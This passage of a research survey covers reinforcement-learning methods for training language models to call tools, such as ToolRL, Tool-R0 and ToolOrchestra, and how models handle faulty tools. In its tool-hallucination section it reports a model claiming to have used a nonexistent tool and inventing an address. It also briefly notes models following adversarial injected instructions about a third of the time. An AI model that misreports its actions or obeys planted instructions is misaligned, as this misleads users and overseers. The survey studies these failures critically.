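Training with ToolRL's reward gave scores about 4 points higher than training with the all-or-nothing reward on both tests, and the corrected version added another 2 points. The ToolRL team likewise reported in its slides, *Reward Is All Tool Learning Needs*, that coarser rewards led to worse final performance. MATCH also chooses training examples by their current difficulty. On API-Bank, this added only 1 point with ToolRL's reward but 5.5 points with the corrected one, bringing the latter's score to 72.2%.

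Qian and colleagues reported average gains of 17% over the original models and 15% over fine-tuned ones. The gain depended heavily on the starting model. On API-Bank, ToolRL raised the score of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 30.7% to 63.2%, but raised the 7-billion-weight model's score only from 62.5% to 64.7%.

ToolRL's reward depends only on the call, so a correct call earns full credit even if the tool would have returned a wrong result. *SpaceTools* (2025) describes a version of this training in which the tools never run, though it requires reference calls. With an outcome reward, the tools usually have to run because the answer depends on what they return. If a tool often returns wrong results during training, attempts that rely on them will earn less. An outcome reward can therefore teach the model some caution about tools, but only about faults that occur in training.

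### Tool-R0: a model that writes its own tasks

ToolRL needs a reference call for every task. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has the model produce both the tasks and the reference calls. It starts with two copies of the same model. One, the Generator, writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the correct call. The other, the Solver, receives the request and the list and has to write the call.

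The Generator earns rewards for tasks that are consistent and suitably difficult. Software checks that the correct call uses a tool from the list, includes every required argument and takes its values from the request. The Solver then tries the task eight times. The Generator gets the full difficulty reward of 1 if the Solver succeeds two to six times. By the published formula, the reward falls to 0.58 for one or seven successes and 0.11 for eight. The reward is zero if the Solver never succeeds, since the task may be impossible. The Solver also rates how well the correct call fits the request.

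After this training, the Generator writes 10,000 tasks. Software removes duplicates and tasks on which the Solver doesn't consistently agree with the Generator's call. It selects 2,000 of the rest and orders them from easy to hard. The Solver trains on these with partial credit, much as in ToolRL, and the cycle repeats twice. These are the average scores on five tests of tool calls:

| Model | Before | After Tool-R0 |
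|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 15.5 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 24.9 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 44.0 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 36.1 | 40.5 |

The smaller models gained far more, as they did in ToolRL. They stopped improving after about three rounds, while Qwen2.5 with 3 billion weights was still improving slowly after five.

Removing the difficulty reward lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average from 47.8 to 43.5, and keeping the Generator fixed lowered it to 41.7. Using the same weights for both roles lowered it much further, to 30.4. Acikgoz and colleagues think the two rewards pulled the shared weights in conflicting directions.

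Tool-R0 also concludes that self-written tasks can be better than data prepared by people, but the evidence for this is weaker. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on four existing datasets, averaged between 43.6 and 46.1. Tool-R0's lead comes entirely from one test, SealTool, where it scored 83.0 and the best alternative scored 72.8. On the other four tests, it averages 38.4, slightly below the models fine-tuned on ToolRL's data (39.4) and on a dataset called ToolACE (39.1). The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Tool-R0 used reinforcement learning while the other models learned by imitation. Self-written tasks seem about as useful as prepared ones here, which is still impressive for a method that needs no examples.

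Agreement between the two copies is a limited check, since they began as the same model and may misunderstand a request in the same way. The tools in these tasks also exist only as descriptions, and the reward depends on matching a call, so the Solver gets no practice in judging whether a tool's result is plausible.

### Outcome rewards and unnecessary calls

A model that uses tools well also has to know when not to call one. In April 2026, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, argued that outcome rewards encourage tool overuse because calls are free. In their analysis, a call is worthwhile if

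P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool) > (λ / R) · (extra cost of the tool)

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for tool calls. An outcome reward sets λ to zero, so even a tiny improvement in accuracy justifies a call. When Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, the average number of calls per problem rose from 2.2 to 6.8.

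They then continued training with a reward that also penalized tool calls. A wrong answer still earned −1, while a correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 per call, up to 16 calls, so it always earned at least 0.2. The 7-billion-parameter model's average number of calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7, and a 32-billion-parameter model's fell from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose by 0.9 points for the larger one. Two of the three tests had only 30 problems each, so these small changes don't show whether the penalty affects accuracy.

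Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieved a similar result without a reward. It trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred response in each pair more likely than the other. Zeng and colleagues paired solutions that used few tool calls with solutions that used many, and marked the former as preferred. This cut the calls of another 32-billion-parameter model by 82.8%.

Outcome rewards don't always increase tool use, however. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, derived a formula for how the share of attempts that use a tool changes during idealized training on one question:

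rate of change of I = I · (1 − I) · (C − D)

I is the share of attempts with at least one tool call, C is the success rate of those attempts, and D is the success rate of attempts without a call. Tool use grows if C is higher than D and declines if C is lower, even though the reward doesn't penalize calls.

Hu and colleagues tested this with a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts images. They first fine-tuned it on examples with different numbers of calls to a zoom tool and a code interpreter, then trained every version with the same outcome reward:

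| Calls in each tool example | Attempts with a call, before rewards | Attempts with a call, after | Accuracy gain from tool access, before | Accuracy gain, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 75.0% | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 58.5% | 20.8% | −14.7 | −2.9 |
| 4 or more | 50.6% | 5.4% | −20.1 | −2.7 |

The model trained on examples with many tool calls used its tools badly at first, and it learned from the reward mostly to avoid them. This is compatible with Zeng and colleagues' result, because both analyses predict more calls when tools improve the chance of success. The drawbacks of making a call matter only once the tool helps.

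The many-call examples averaged 161 tokens of reasoning before each call, compared with 623 in the one-call examples. Hu and colleagues built a smaller training set from the many-call examples with the most reasoning per call, and repeated it to keep the amount of training similar. After the same reinforcement learning, access to tools raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. Shortening the reasoning in a similar set, without changing the calls, reduced accuracy on all five tests.

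To address overuse of tools, *ToolVision* runs the model on each question with and without them before reinforcement learning begins. During training, it gives extra reward for successful tool use only on questions where tools helped in that comparison. Rewards that include cost can also train a controller to delegate work to other models.

### Do tools make easy problems harder?

Zeng and colleagues also found that tool access lowered accuracy on easy problems. They had each model try the 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K eight times without tools. A problem counted as easy for that model if at least half of its eight answers were correct, and as hard otherwise. The models then tried the problems another eight times with a Python interpreter available. The last two columns of the table combine the results for the two groups, weighted by their published sizes.

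| Model | Easy, no tools | Easy, tools | Hard, no tools | Hard, tools | All, no tools | All, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.28 | 95.01 | 11.22 | 17.03 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 | 97.97 | 86.48 | 11.91 | 62.86 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.29 | 94.18 | 9.01 | 20.06 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.98 | 72.84 | 23.38 | 68.54 | 36.4 | 69.7 |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.86 | 96.93 | 19.26 | 52.74 | 82.0 | 92.0 |

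Most models did worse on easy problems and better on hard ones when they used tools. But sorting the problems into easy and hard this way exaggerates both effects, because the same eight answers determine both a problem's group and the model's score without tools. Some problems count as easy partly because the model got lucky, and it is unlikely to be as lucky when it tries them again with tools.

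An invented example shows how large this can be. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving any problem, with or without a tool. It tries each problem eight times without the tool. Problems it solves at least four times count as easy, and the rest count as hard. By chance, the easy problems average 60.7% and the hard ones 31.2%. When the model tries again with the tool, both groups score about 50%. The tool then seems to lower scores by 10.7 points on easy problems and raise them by 18.8 points on hard ones.

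The totals for all problems don't have this bias. GPT-5.2 fell by 3.8 points overall and Gemini 3 by 2.2, so tool access did lower their scores in this test. The totals also limit how much the reported losses on easy problems could be exaggerated. If tools didn't reduce accuracy on hard problems, GPT-5.2's true loss on easy ones was at least 4.0 points, compared with the reported 4.3. For Gemini 3, the minimum is 2.6 points, far below the reported 11.5.

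Zeng and colleagues ran a less noisy version of the comparison, sorting problems from GSM8K and two competitions by how often each was solved in 1,024 attempts without tools. With that many attempts, luck changes a problem's solve rate by only a percentage point or two. Tools still lowered accuracy on problems that the models almost always solved, and they helped most on problems solved roughly 10% to 40% of the time, depending on the model. The overall pattern is therefore real, although the effect sizes in the table are less reliable.

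It is less clear that the calls caused the loss. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per easy problem, so at most about a tenth of its attempts included one. To explain the whole loss of 4.3 points, calls would have had to make a correct answer wrong in at least 43% of those attempts. A change in the prompt or answer format seems more likely to explain part of the loss.

Some of the scores without tools are also suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 96.1% on the full set by the same calculation, while Gemini 3 scored 85.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 36.4%. Claude is unlikely to find school arithmetic that hard, so problems with the test setup may account for some of its large gain with tools.

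SimpleTIR-7B, whose training filtered out attempts with steps that contributed nothing, improved on both groups. This suggests that a model can learn to use tools without losing accuracy on easy problems.

### Reasoning and invented tools

Zeng and colleagues also tested models on requests for which none of the available tools were relevant. The strongest models correctly made no call in 80.2% of cases and the open models in 62.5%. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied whether training a model to reason worsens a similar failure, tool hallucination.

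Their test covers 296 tools. In one version, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the prompt provides no tools. In the other, the only available tool is irrelevant. The right response in both is to explain that the necessary tool is missing. In one example, a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to find a restaurant's address with a tool that did not exist. The model wrote that it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Because no software had run, there was no error message to show that the address was made up.

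Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on synthetic tool tasks in two ways. The data, reward and settings were the same, but only one version had to write out its reasoning before a call. The table gives hallucination rates and the average reward on separate tool tasks:

| Qwen2.5-7B | No tool available | Only an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
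| Trained without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Reinforcement learning alone therefore explains little of the increase. But the model with written reasoning also learned the tasks much better. Yin and colleagues don't compare the two versions at equal reward, so some of the difference may come from learning tool use more thoroughly rather than from the reasoning itself.

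Learning to call tools whenever possible probably doesn't fully explain the rise in hallucination. In another experiment, the team trained the original model on GSM8K's mathematics problems without tools, and hallucination still rose as training progressed.

The model's scores on two tests of general instruction following fell only slightly after training, from 62.4 to 59.8 and from 60.8 to 59.4. Its score on BFCL's multi-turn conversations rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A model can get better at using the tools it has while becoming much more likely to invent one it lacks, and a test that always provides the right tool won't reveal this.

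Reasoning also raised the rate in other models, but often by much less. With no tool available, the rate was 10.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17.6% for its reasoning version, R1. For Kimi K2, another large open model, it was 1.0% without extended reasoning and 4.4% with it. The jump to 90.2% is therefore specific to one small model and one training method, and is not typical of reasoning models.

Another language model scored the responses and counted a direct answer as a hallucination even if it didn't mention a tool. The team had removed questions that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge, so a direct answer would normally have been invented.

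Telling the model not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, reducing hallucination from 90.2% to 87.5%. DPO worked better. It trained the model to prefer responses that reported a missing tool, but also responses that used the tool when it was available, so that the model wouldn't learn to refuse everything. Hallucination fell to 55.8% with no tool and 71.4% with an irrelevant one, but the reward on tool tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34.

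Yin and colleagues tested only two remedies, which is too few to support their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable. They did not try including requests with missing tools in the reinforcement learning itself. The synthetic tasks always came with the tools they required, so the model was never rewarded for saying that it couldn't do something. Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning before a call is useful when the right tool is available.

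### Why training can collapse

Long tasks can cause a more basic failure, in which the model stops producing usable tool calls. Hao, Jin and colleagues trained two small models on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL V3 in their June 2026 paper, *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*. The models earned a positive reward only if they completed the whole interaction.

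The problem was with control tokens, the markers that separate parts of the output, such as the start of a tool call and the end of a turn. As training progressed, these markers became too likely and began to appear inside ordinary answers. Eventually, Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote little except the marker that opens a tool call, followed immediately by the marker that ends the turn. It named no tool and gave no input, so the software had nothing to run.

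The model could still use tools after the collapse. On ACEBench, a different test with its own call format, it scored 24.8, close to the original model's 26.0. When the test used the format from training, the collapsed model scored 0 and the original scored 31.6.

Hao and colleagues tried several ways of adding supervision, meaning training on correct solutions. The table gives the percentage of BFCL tasks completed:

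| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Correct solutions only | 16.8 | 20.0 |
| Rewards only | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Correct solutions first, then rewards | 17.3 | 0.0 |
| Correct solutions mixed into each group of attempts | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Rewards alternating with solutions to failed tasks | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| The same, plus written reflections on the attempts | 25.8 | 19.5 |

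Training on correct solutions before reinforcement learning prevented the collapse in Qwen2.5 but only delayed it in Qwen3. Mixing the solutions into the groups of attempts also failed, probably because they were too different from what the model itself would write. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked for both models. After some reinforcement learning, the model trained on correct solutions to the tasks where all its attempts had failed, then returned to reinforcement learning. Rewards give no direction on such tasks because every attempt scores the same, but a correct solution shows what to do and how to format the call.

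For Qwen3, even the best alternating method was only 3.3 points better than correct solutions alone, so rewards added little there. Both models are tiny by current standards, and 300 tasks is a small training set. The experiments don't show how often larger models collapse in this way.

The repair also made Qwen2.5 more dependent on the training format. In ACEBench's own format, the version with reflections scored 12.0 and the one without them 8.8, compared with 26.0 for the original model. In the training format, they scored 25.8 and 21.6 on ACEBench's unfamiliar tools, still below the original model's 31.6.

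## ToolOrchestra: training the controller that delegates to other models

HuggingGPT's controller was a general-purpose language model that hadn't been trained for the job, and it planned every task before any tool ran. In November 2025, Su, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong used reinforcement learning to train a controller that decides step by step. They started from Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights, and called the trained version Orchestrator. Their paper, *ToolOrchestra*, later appeared at the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

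Orchestrator's basic tools are web search, local document search, a code interpreter, and functions for particular services, such as looking up a flight's status. It can also call other language models, including specialists in mathematics or coding and much larger general models such as GPT-5. It follows ReAct's loop of reasoning, calling a tool and receiving the result, for up to 50 turns.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the Alon-Tarsi number of a large graph, a quantity from graph theory, and wants to keep the cost down. Orchestrator looks up the definition with a cheap local search, requests an upper bound for this type of graph, and then writes its answer.

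### How prompted controllers delegate

Su and colleagues first tested whether prompting was enough. They gave GPT-5 and the untrained Qwen3-8B the same four models to call and told them to get the best results at the lowest cost. The test used 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions in many subjects. An earlier version of *ToolOrchestra*, submitted to another conference, gives the share of calls that went to each model:

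| Model called | GPT-5 as controller | Qwen3-8B as controller | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 73% | 33% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 5% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 16% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2% | 5% | 6% |

GPT-5 made 98% of its calls to itself or a smaller version of itself, while Qwen3-8B mostly called GPT-5. ToolOrchestra describes two biases, one towards related models and one towards the strongest model regardless of cost.

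Uneven shares can be reasonable, since GPT-5 may be the only one of the four models that can answer a hard question. GPT-5's own scores are better evidence of a problem. It answered 35.1% of the HLE questions correctly with only the basic tools, but just 21.2% when it could also call other models, which is lower than the 23.4% it scored with no tools. It could have ignored the extra models, so its score probably fell because it relied on them for questions it should have worked on itself.

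Qwen3-8B's HLE score rose from 4.7% with basic tools to 30.6% with the larger models, while its average cost per question rose from 1.3 to 27.6 US cents.

Training a controller does not automatically remove such biases. *SkillOrchestra* (2026) found that Router-R1, another controller trained with reinforcement learning, made 98% of its calls to Llama 3.1 70B and less than 1% to each of the other models. A controller can apparently learn to rely on one large model as a safe choice and stop trying the others.

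### Descriptions based on observed attempts

HuggingGPT relied on model descriptions written by their uploaders. Su and colleagues instead had each language model attempt ten randomly chosen training tasks. Another language model then described the first model's strengths and weaknesses, based on the tasks, the attempts and whether each attempt had succeeded.

The description of Qwen3-32B, for example, says that the model is strong in mathematics and biology but mixed in chemistry, where it has particular trouble with exact chemical names. It also warns that the model sometimes gets the parameters of function calls wrong. A controller can therefore send a biology question to Qwen3-32B and a question about a chemical name to another model. Few uploaders would include such warnings, and the method also works for models that have no published description.

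Ten tasks are a small sample, however. If a model solves eight of them, its true success rate on similar tasks could plausibly range from about 44% to 97%, and an assessment of its chemistry skills may rest on one or two questions. A description also gives only a general idea of a model's reliability, so the controller still has to decide whether to accept a particular answer.

### A reward for correctness, cost, speed and preferences

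During training, Orchestrator makes eight attempts at each task. A failed attempt earns nothing. A successful one earns a weighted sum:

R = a · correctness + b · cheapness + c · speed + Σ dₜ · (calls to tool t)

The weights a, b, c and dₜ lie between 0 and 1 and represent what the user wants. Cheapness is the negative of the cost in dollars, and speed is the negative of the time taken. The software rescales each quantity across the attempts at a task, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If all attempts have the same value for a quantity, that quantity counts as 0.

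Suppose that a user cares most about correctness (a = 1), somewhat about cost (b = 0.5), a little about speed (c = 0.2), and would like the system to use local search (d = 0.3). The table shows three invented attempts:

| Attempt | Solved? | Cost | Time | Local searches | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 10 cents | 6 minutes | 2 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| B | Yes | 30 cents | 4 minutes | 0 | 1.1 | 0.24 |
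| C | No | 5 cents | 2 minutes | 0 | 0 | −1.33 |

Costs range from 5 to 30 cents, so attempt A's 10 cents gives it a cheapness score of 0.8. It earns 1 for correctness, 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for cost, 0.3 for local search, and nothing for speed because it was the slowest. Attempt B earns 1 for correctness and 0.1 for speed. Attempt C was the cheapest and fastest, but its low cost earns nothing because its answer was wrong. Training makes both correct attempts more likely, A much more than B.

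If A and B are the only attempts, however, correctness counts as 0 because both are correct, and only the other terms matter. A then earns 0.8 and B earns 0.2, so their advantages are 1 and −1, and training makes B less likely even though it solved the task. On tasks that Orchestrator always solves, the reward favors only cheaper, faster solutions and the user's preferred tools, so Orchestrator can learn to stop calling GPT-5 for easy questions.

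The preference terms are cruder. In one of the paper's examples, a company employee has confidential information on a server and wants to avoid outside services. The weights are 1 for local search and two models that the company can host itself, and 0 for everything else, including cost. No weight can be negative, so a web search that sends out confidential text does not reduce the attempt's reward. Extra calls to the local tools increase the reward even if they contribute nothing to the answer.

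Su and colleagues used a similar score to test how well models followed user preferences in new instructions. Orchestrator scored 46.7 on HLE, while Claude Opus 4.1, the best prompted controller, scored 40.2. Failed tasks score zero here too, so the score combines accuracy with following preferences and doesn't show how often Orchestrator used a tool the user wanted to avoid.

### Results from November 2025

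The main tests were the text-only questions in HLE, FRAMES and τ²-Bench. FRAMES has 824 questions that each require information from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles. In τ²-Bench, a model uses tools to solve a customer's problem in conversation, for example with an airline booking. Scores are percentages, and cost and time are averages per question over HLE and FRAMES:

| Model | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) | Minutes |
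|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Basic | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 | 19.8 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and models | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic and models | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Basic and models | 32.8 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic and models | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 | 18.3 |
| Orchestrator | Basic and models | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 | 8.2 |

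In the main comparison, Orchestrator scored 37.1% on HLE and GPT-5 scored 35.1%, and the researchers calculated that Orchestrator was 2.5 times as efficient. However, Orchestrator could call GPT-5 as a tool, while GPT-5 had only the basic tools. The result therefore shows that a small controller with access to GPT-5 can do slightly better than GPT-5 alone, for much less money, but not that a model with 8 billion weights can match GPT-5 by itself.

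Orchestrator scored only 2.3 points higher than GPT-5 on FRAMES and 2.5 points higher on τ²-Bench, though the paper also describes it as winning "by a wide margin" on both. With 824 questions, each FRAMES score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the lead there could be due to chance. OpenAI had reported a τ²-Bench score of 84.2% for GPT-5, higher than Orchestrator's, but Su and colleagues could not reproduce that figure. The savings are much clearer, as Orchestrator cost about 30% as much as GPT-5 on average over HLE and FRAMES, and about 33% as much on τ²-Bench.

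Comparing Orchestrator with the untrained Qwen3-8B best isolates the effect of training, because both started with the same weights and had the same tools. Training added 6.5 points on HLE, 7.4 on FRAMES and 7.9 on τ²-Bench, and cut the average cost by two thirds. Across the three tests, calls to GPT-5 fell from 6.0 to 1.6 per task, while local searches rose from 0.8 to 1.8.

Access to strong models accounts for much more of the final HLE score than training does. It raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score by 26 points. The earlier version of *ToolOrchestra* reports that even ToolLLaMA improved from 1.3% to 18.8% on HLE when it could call the larger models.

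### Unfamiliar models and prices

To be as easy to extend as HuggingGPT, a trained controller must also work with models it did not call in training. Su and colleagues replaced the models in the tool set with others, such as Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o and the coding model Codestral, and wrote their descriptions by the same method. The set was not entirely new, because one replacement, Gemma 3 27B, had appeared in training in a different role.

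| Model | Tools | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Basic and unfamiliar models | 22.0 | 73.8 | 48.8 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Basic and unfamiliar models | 12.6 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 37.9 |
| GPT-5 | Basic and unfamiliar models | 16.4 | 54.8 | 44.8 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Basic | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |

Of all the controllers given these tools, Orchestrator had the highest scores and the lowest cost. It also did better than Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools, the fairest counterpart to the earlier comparison with GPT-5. Its lead over the untrained Qwen3-8B was larger than it had been with the familiar models, especially on FRAMES. This is good evidence that Orchestrator learned something general about delegation from its training.

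Without GPT-5 in the tool set, though, Orchestrator's absolute scores fell by 15 points on HLE and 31 on τ²-Bench, and its cost nearly quadrupled.

The researchers also tested Orchestrator with a price list that was not used in training. Its scores hardly changed, and its average cost fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents. The researchers interpret this as adaptation to the new prices, but the cost would also have fallen if Orchestrator had made the same calls and the open models had been cheaper on the new list. Showing adaptation would require comparing its calls under the two price lists.

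### Which tool failures occur in training

ToolOrchestra gave each training example a random subset of the tools and varied their prices between examples. Orchestrator's training therefore included working without a tool it might otherwise have used and choosing between models as their relative prices changed.

It was trained much less on broken tools. The training data combined an existing collection of questions with about 4,000 tasks in ten areas such as travel, medicine and finance. For each area, a language model generated a database, functions that read or change it, and tasks with reference calls that solve them. The researchers then removed tasks whose reference calls raised an error, tasks that language models failed in all eight attempts, and tasks that needed no action.

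Like ToolLLM's filter for working APIs, this leaves only tasks in which the right calls work. An error therefore usually means that the controller wrote a bad call, and the controller rarely has to work around a service that is down. The tasks also have no silent failures, in which a correct call returns a false result. The functions return what is in the invented database, and the software judges success by comparing the final state of that database with the reference solution.

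The language models among the tools do make mistakes during training. If Orchestrator accepts a wrong answer from a small mathematics model and fails the task, it receives no reward, so it can learn which models to avoid for which questions. It might also learn to check an answer with a second model when the extra accuracy is worth the cost. ToolOrchestra treats its ordinary functions as reliable and its models as fallible, which is more realistic than HuggingGPT, which treated all its models' outputs as equally reliable. However, none of the experiments deliberately changes a tool's answer, so they don't show how cautious Orchestrator became.

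A table in the earlier version of *ToolOrchestra* reports a related test with adversarial instructions. Orchestrator did not follow them in 65.4% of the examples, compared with 58.7% for GPT-5 and 52.3% for Claude Opus 4.1, but it still followed them about a third of the time.

### Planning in rounds and choosing when to delegate

ToolOrchestra makes one decision per turn, so it can respond to every result, but it has to run independent parts of a task one after another. *E³-ORCH* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combines this turn-by-turn approach with HuggingGPT's planning. Its controller, which has 7 billion weights, sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks needed to reach it, and assigns each to a model. Subtasks that don't depend on each other run at the same time. When the results come back, the controller either sets the next goal or answers. Between 16.7% and 40.4% of its calls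 ran in parallel, depending on the test.

To find out which decisions helped, the team returned to a goal or plan partway through an attempt, generated alternatives, and compared the results. Each decision earns separate rewards for later success, for cost, and for a plan that is well formed and runs. The last reward can discourage only failures that show up as a malformed plan or an error when the plan runs.

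Liu and colleagues also tested removing the cost reward. Scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points, depending on the type of task, and the weighted number of output tokens rose by 24% to 82%. With the reward, the controller learned to use the cheaper of two models more on a mathematics test, where its share of calls rose from 59% to 75% during training, and less in the household game ALFWorld, where its share fell from 55% to 32%. E³-ORCH had the best scores on all seven of its benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.8 points, but the comparison did not include ToolOrchestra.

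*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on whether to delegate at all. In each turn, its controller either answers directly or divides the task and assigns the parts to other models. A correct attempt scores between 0.9 and 1, depending on its cost. A wrong one scores at most 0.1, for a properly formatted plan, so a cheap wrong answer can never outscore an expensive correct one.

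Su and colleagues' most interesting experiment concerns the biases they found in prompted controllers. During reinforcement learning, the other models are identified to the controller only by labels such as "Worker 1", which the software reassigns for each attempt. When the team trained a version with the models' real names, accuracy rose by less than one point in each area, but the cost per query rose from $0.16 to $0.82. A well-known name can evidently lead a controller to choose a stronger, more expensive model that adds little accuracy.

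Across 13 benchmarks, Uno-Orchestra averaged 77.0% at about $0.10 per query. Cui and colleagues also ran ToolOrchestra on these benchmarks, and their figures give an average of about 44% at $0.81 per query. That cost conflicts with the low costs Su and colleagues reported. ToolOrchestra also scored lower than Uno-Orchestra's controller did before any training (48.1%), which suggests that ToolOrchestra may not have been working as intended in this setup. An independent team would need to run both systems to settle the question.

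None of these systems has a separate reward for stopping at the right time. Zhang (2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* and found no method that explicitly trains this decision. ToolOrchestra's rewards for speed and low cost encourage early stopping only indirectly, and only when the answer is right. The decision matters more as the number of steps grows. Orchestrator stops after 50 turns at most, whereas Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reports that Kimi K2.6 can coordinate up to 300 subordinate agents over 4,000 steps.

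## What models do when a tool gives a wrong answer

Researchers test how models handle wrong results by breaking a tool in a known way and recording whether the model uses the bad result, flags it as possibly wrong or finds another way to finish the task.

### Where an error comes from

Sun and colleagues distinguish three sources of error: the input, the context and the tool itself. Input errors are the most likely to produce an error message, but an ambiguous search query is still valid, so the search engine returns pages about the wrong subject without an error message. A context error can occur when a household robot plans a task before it has seen what is inside the cupboards. When the tool itself is wrong, there is usually no error message. For example, an object detector that mistakes a tomato for an apple returns "apple" in the normal format.

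The right remedy depends on the source of the error. Sun and colleagues divide remedies into refining, which means rewriting the input or adding context, and replacing, which means improving the tool or switching to a different tool or a person. Refining works well when an error message shows what to fix, but if a broken calculator returns 0.59 for 400 / 1400, rewriting the division is unlikely to help. A model therefore has to detect the failure, work out its source and choose a remedy. Sun and colleagues tested only detection, because the later steps depend on it.

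Some errors don't need correcting because they don't affect the task. For a robot fetching a tomato, mistaking the tomato for an apple makes the task fail, but failing to detect a loaf of bread does not.

### A broken calculator

In their 2024 experiment, Sun and colleagues gave five models arithmetic problems such as 9 × (20 + 7), together with a calculator's output. They generated 300 problems, each with three whole numbers and two operations. To simulate a broken calculator, they changed one digit of the right answer, added or removed digits, or reversed the sign. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

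| Model | Best without calculator | Working calculator | Broken calculator | Broken, with step-by-step reasoning | Same, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 | 22.7 | 46 | 81 |
| GPT-4 | 89.7 | 97.7 | 76.0 | 86 | 89 |
| Command-R | 63.3 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 29 | 42 |
| Command-R+ | 77.3 | 93.7 | 56.7 | 60 | 84 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 83.7 | 93 | 95 |

With the plain prompt, every model did worse with a broken calculator than without one. The paper's text gives the largest drop as 47%, which matches the result for Command-R, but its table shows a drop of 62.6 points for GPT-3.5. The models tended to copy the wrong number and invent a justification for it.

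The warning that the tool could be wrong, with an instruction to verify its output, raised GPT-3.5's score by 35 points. GPT-4 and Gemini gained only two or three points because they were already doing well. Worked examples in the prompt helped GPT-3.5 even more, bringing its score to 87% without a warning and 89% with one.

The team also mixed wrong results with an equal number of correct ones and asked the models only to accept or reject each. With the plain prompt, GPT-3.5 made the right decision 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So it could often recognize errors that it failed to correct when it had to give the answer itself. In this test, warnings led the smaller models to reject many correct results.

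Whether a model rejected a wrong number depended more on how many characters had changed than on the size of the error. Most models also detected a wrong last digit more easily than a wrong digit elsewhere. The 0.59 in the earlier example would presumably be hard to catch, since it differs from 0.29 in only one digit, which isn't the last.

### Judging an object detector

The calculator's errors were artificial, so the team also used real errors from a simulated household robot's tools. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the robot's camera image, its task and the objects its detector had found. The models had to reject the detector's output if it contained an error that mattered to the task. The best F1 score was 69 out of 100, and the general warning changed no score by more than a point. The models often rejected output that was good enough for the task, including output with no mistakes.

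The result was more encouraging for the robot's action planner, where a list of typical failures, such as reaching for an object that is too far away, raised Gemini's score from 49 to 63 without step-by-step reasoning. The general warning had raised it only to 55. Specific advice seems to help more, though the datasets were small, with 490 planner outputs and 214 detector outputs.

Visual ChatGPT's controller was worse off than these models because it had no access to the picture and had to rely on its image tools.

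### Faults in the middle of a task

Sun and colleagues studied one tool result at a time. Obada Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (October 2026) tests what happens when a tool fails partway through a longer task. Its 24 tasks came from the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn conversations and involved simulated services such as a file system, travel booking and share trading.

The six models were a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one from each of three families: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. In each trial, the software injected at most one fault, and later calls worked normally. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials and analyzed 1,694, leaving out those in which the planned fault never occurred, usually because the model didn't call the affected tool.

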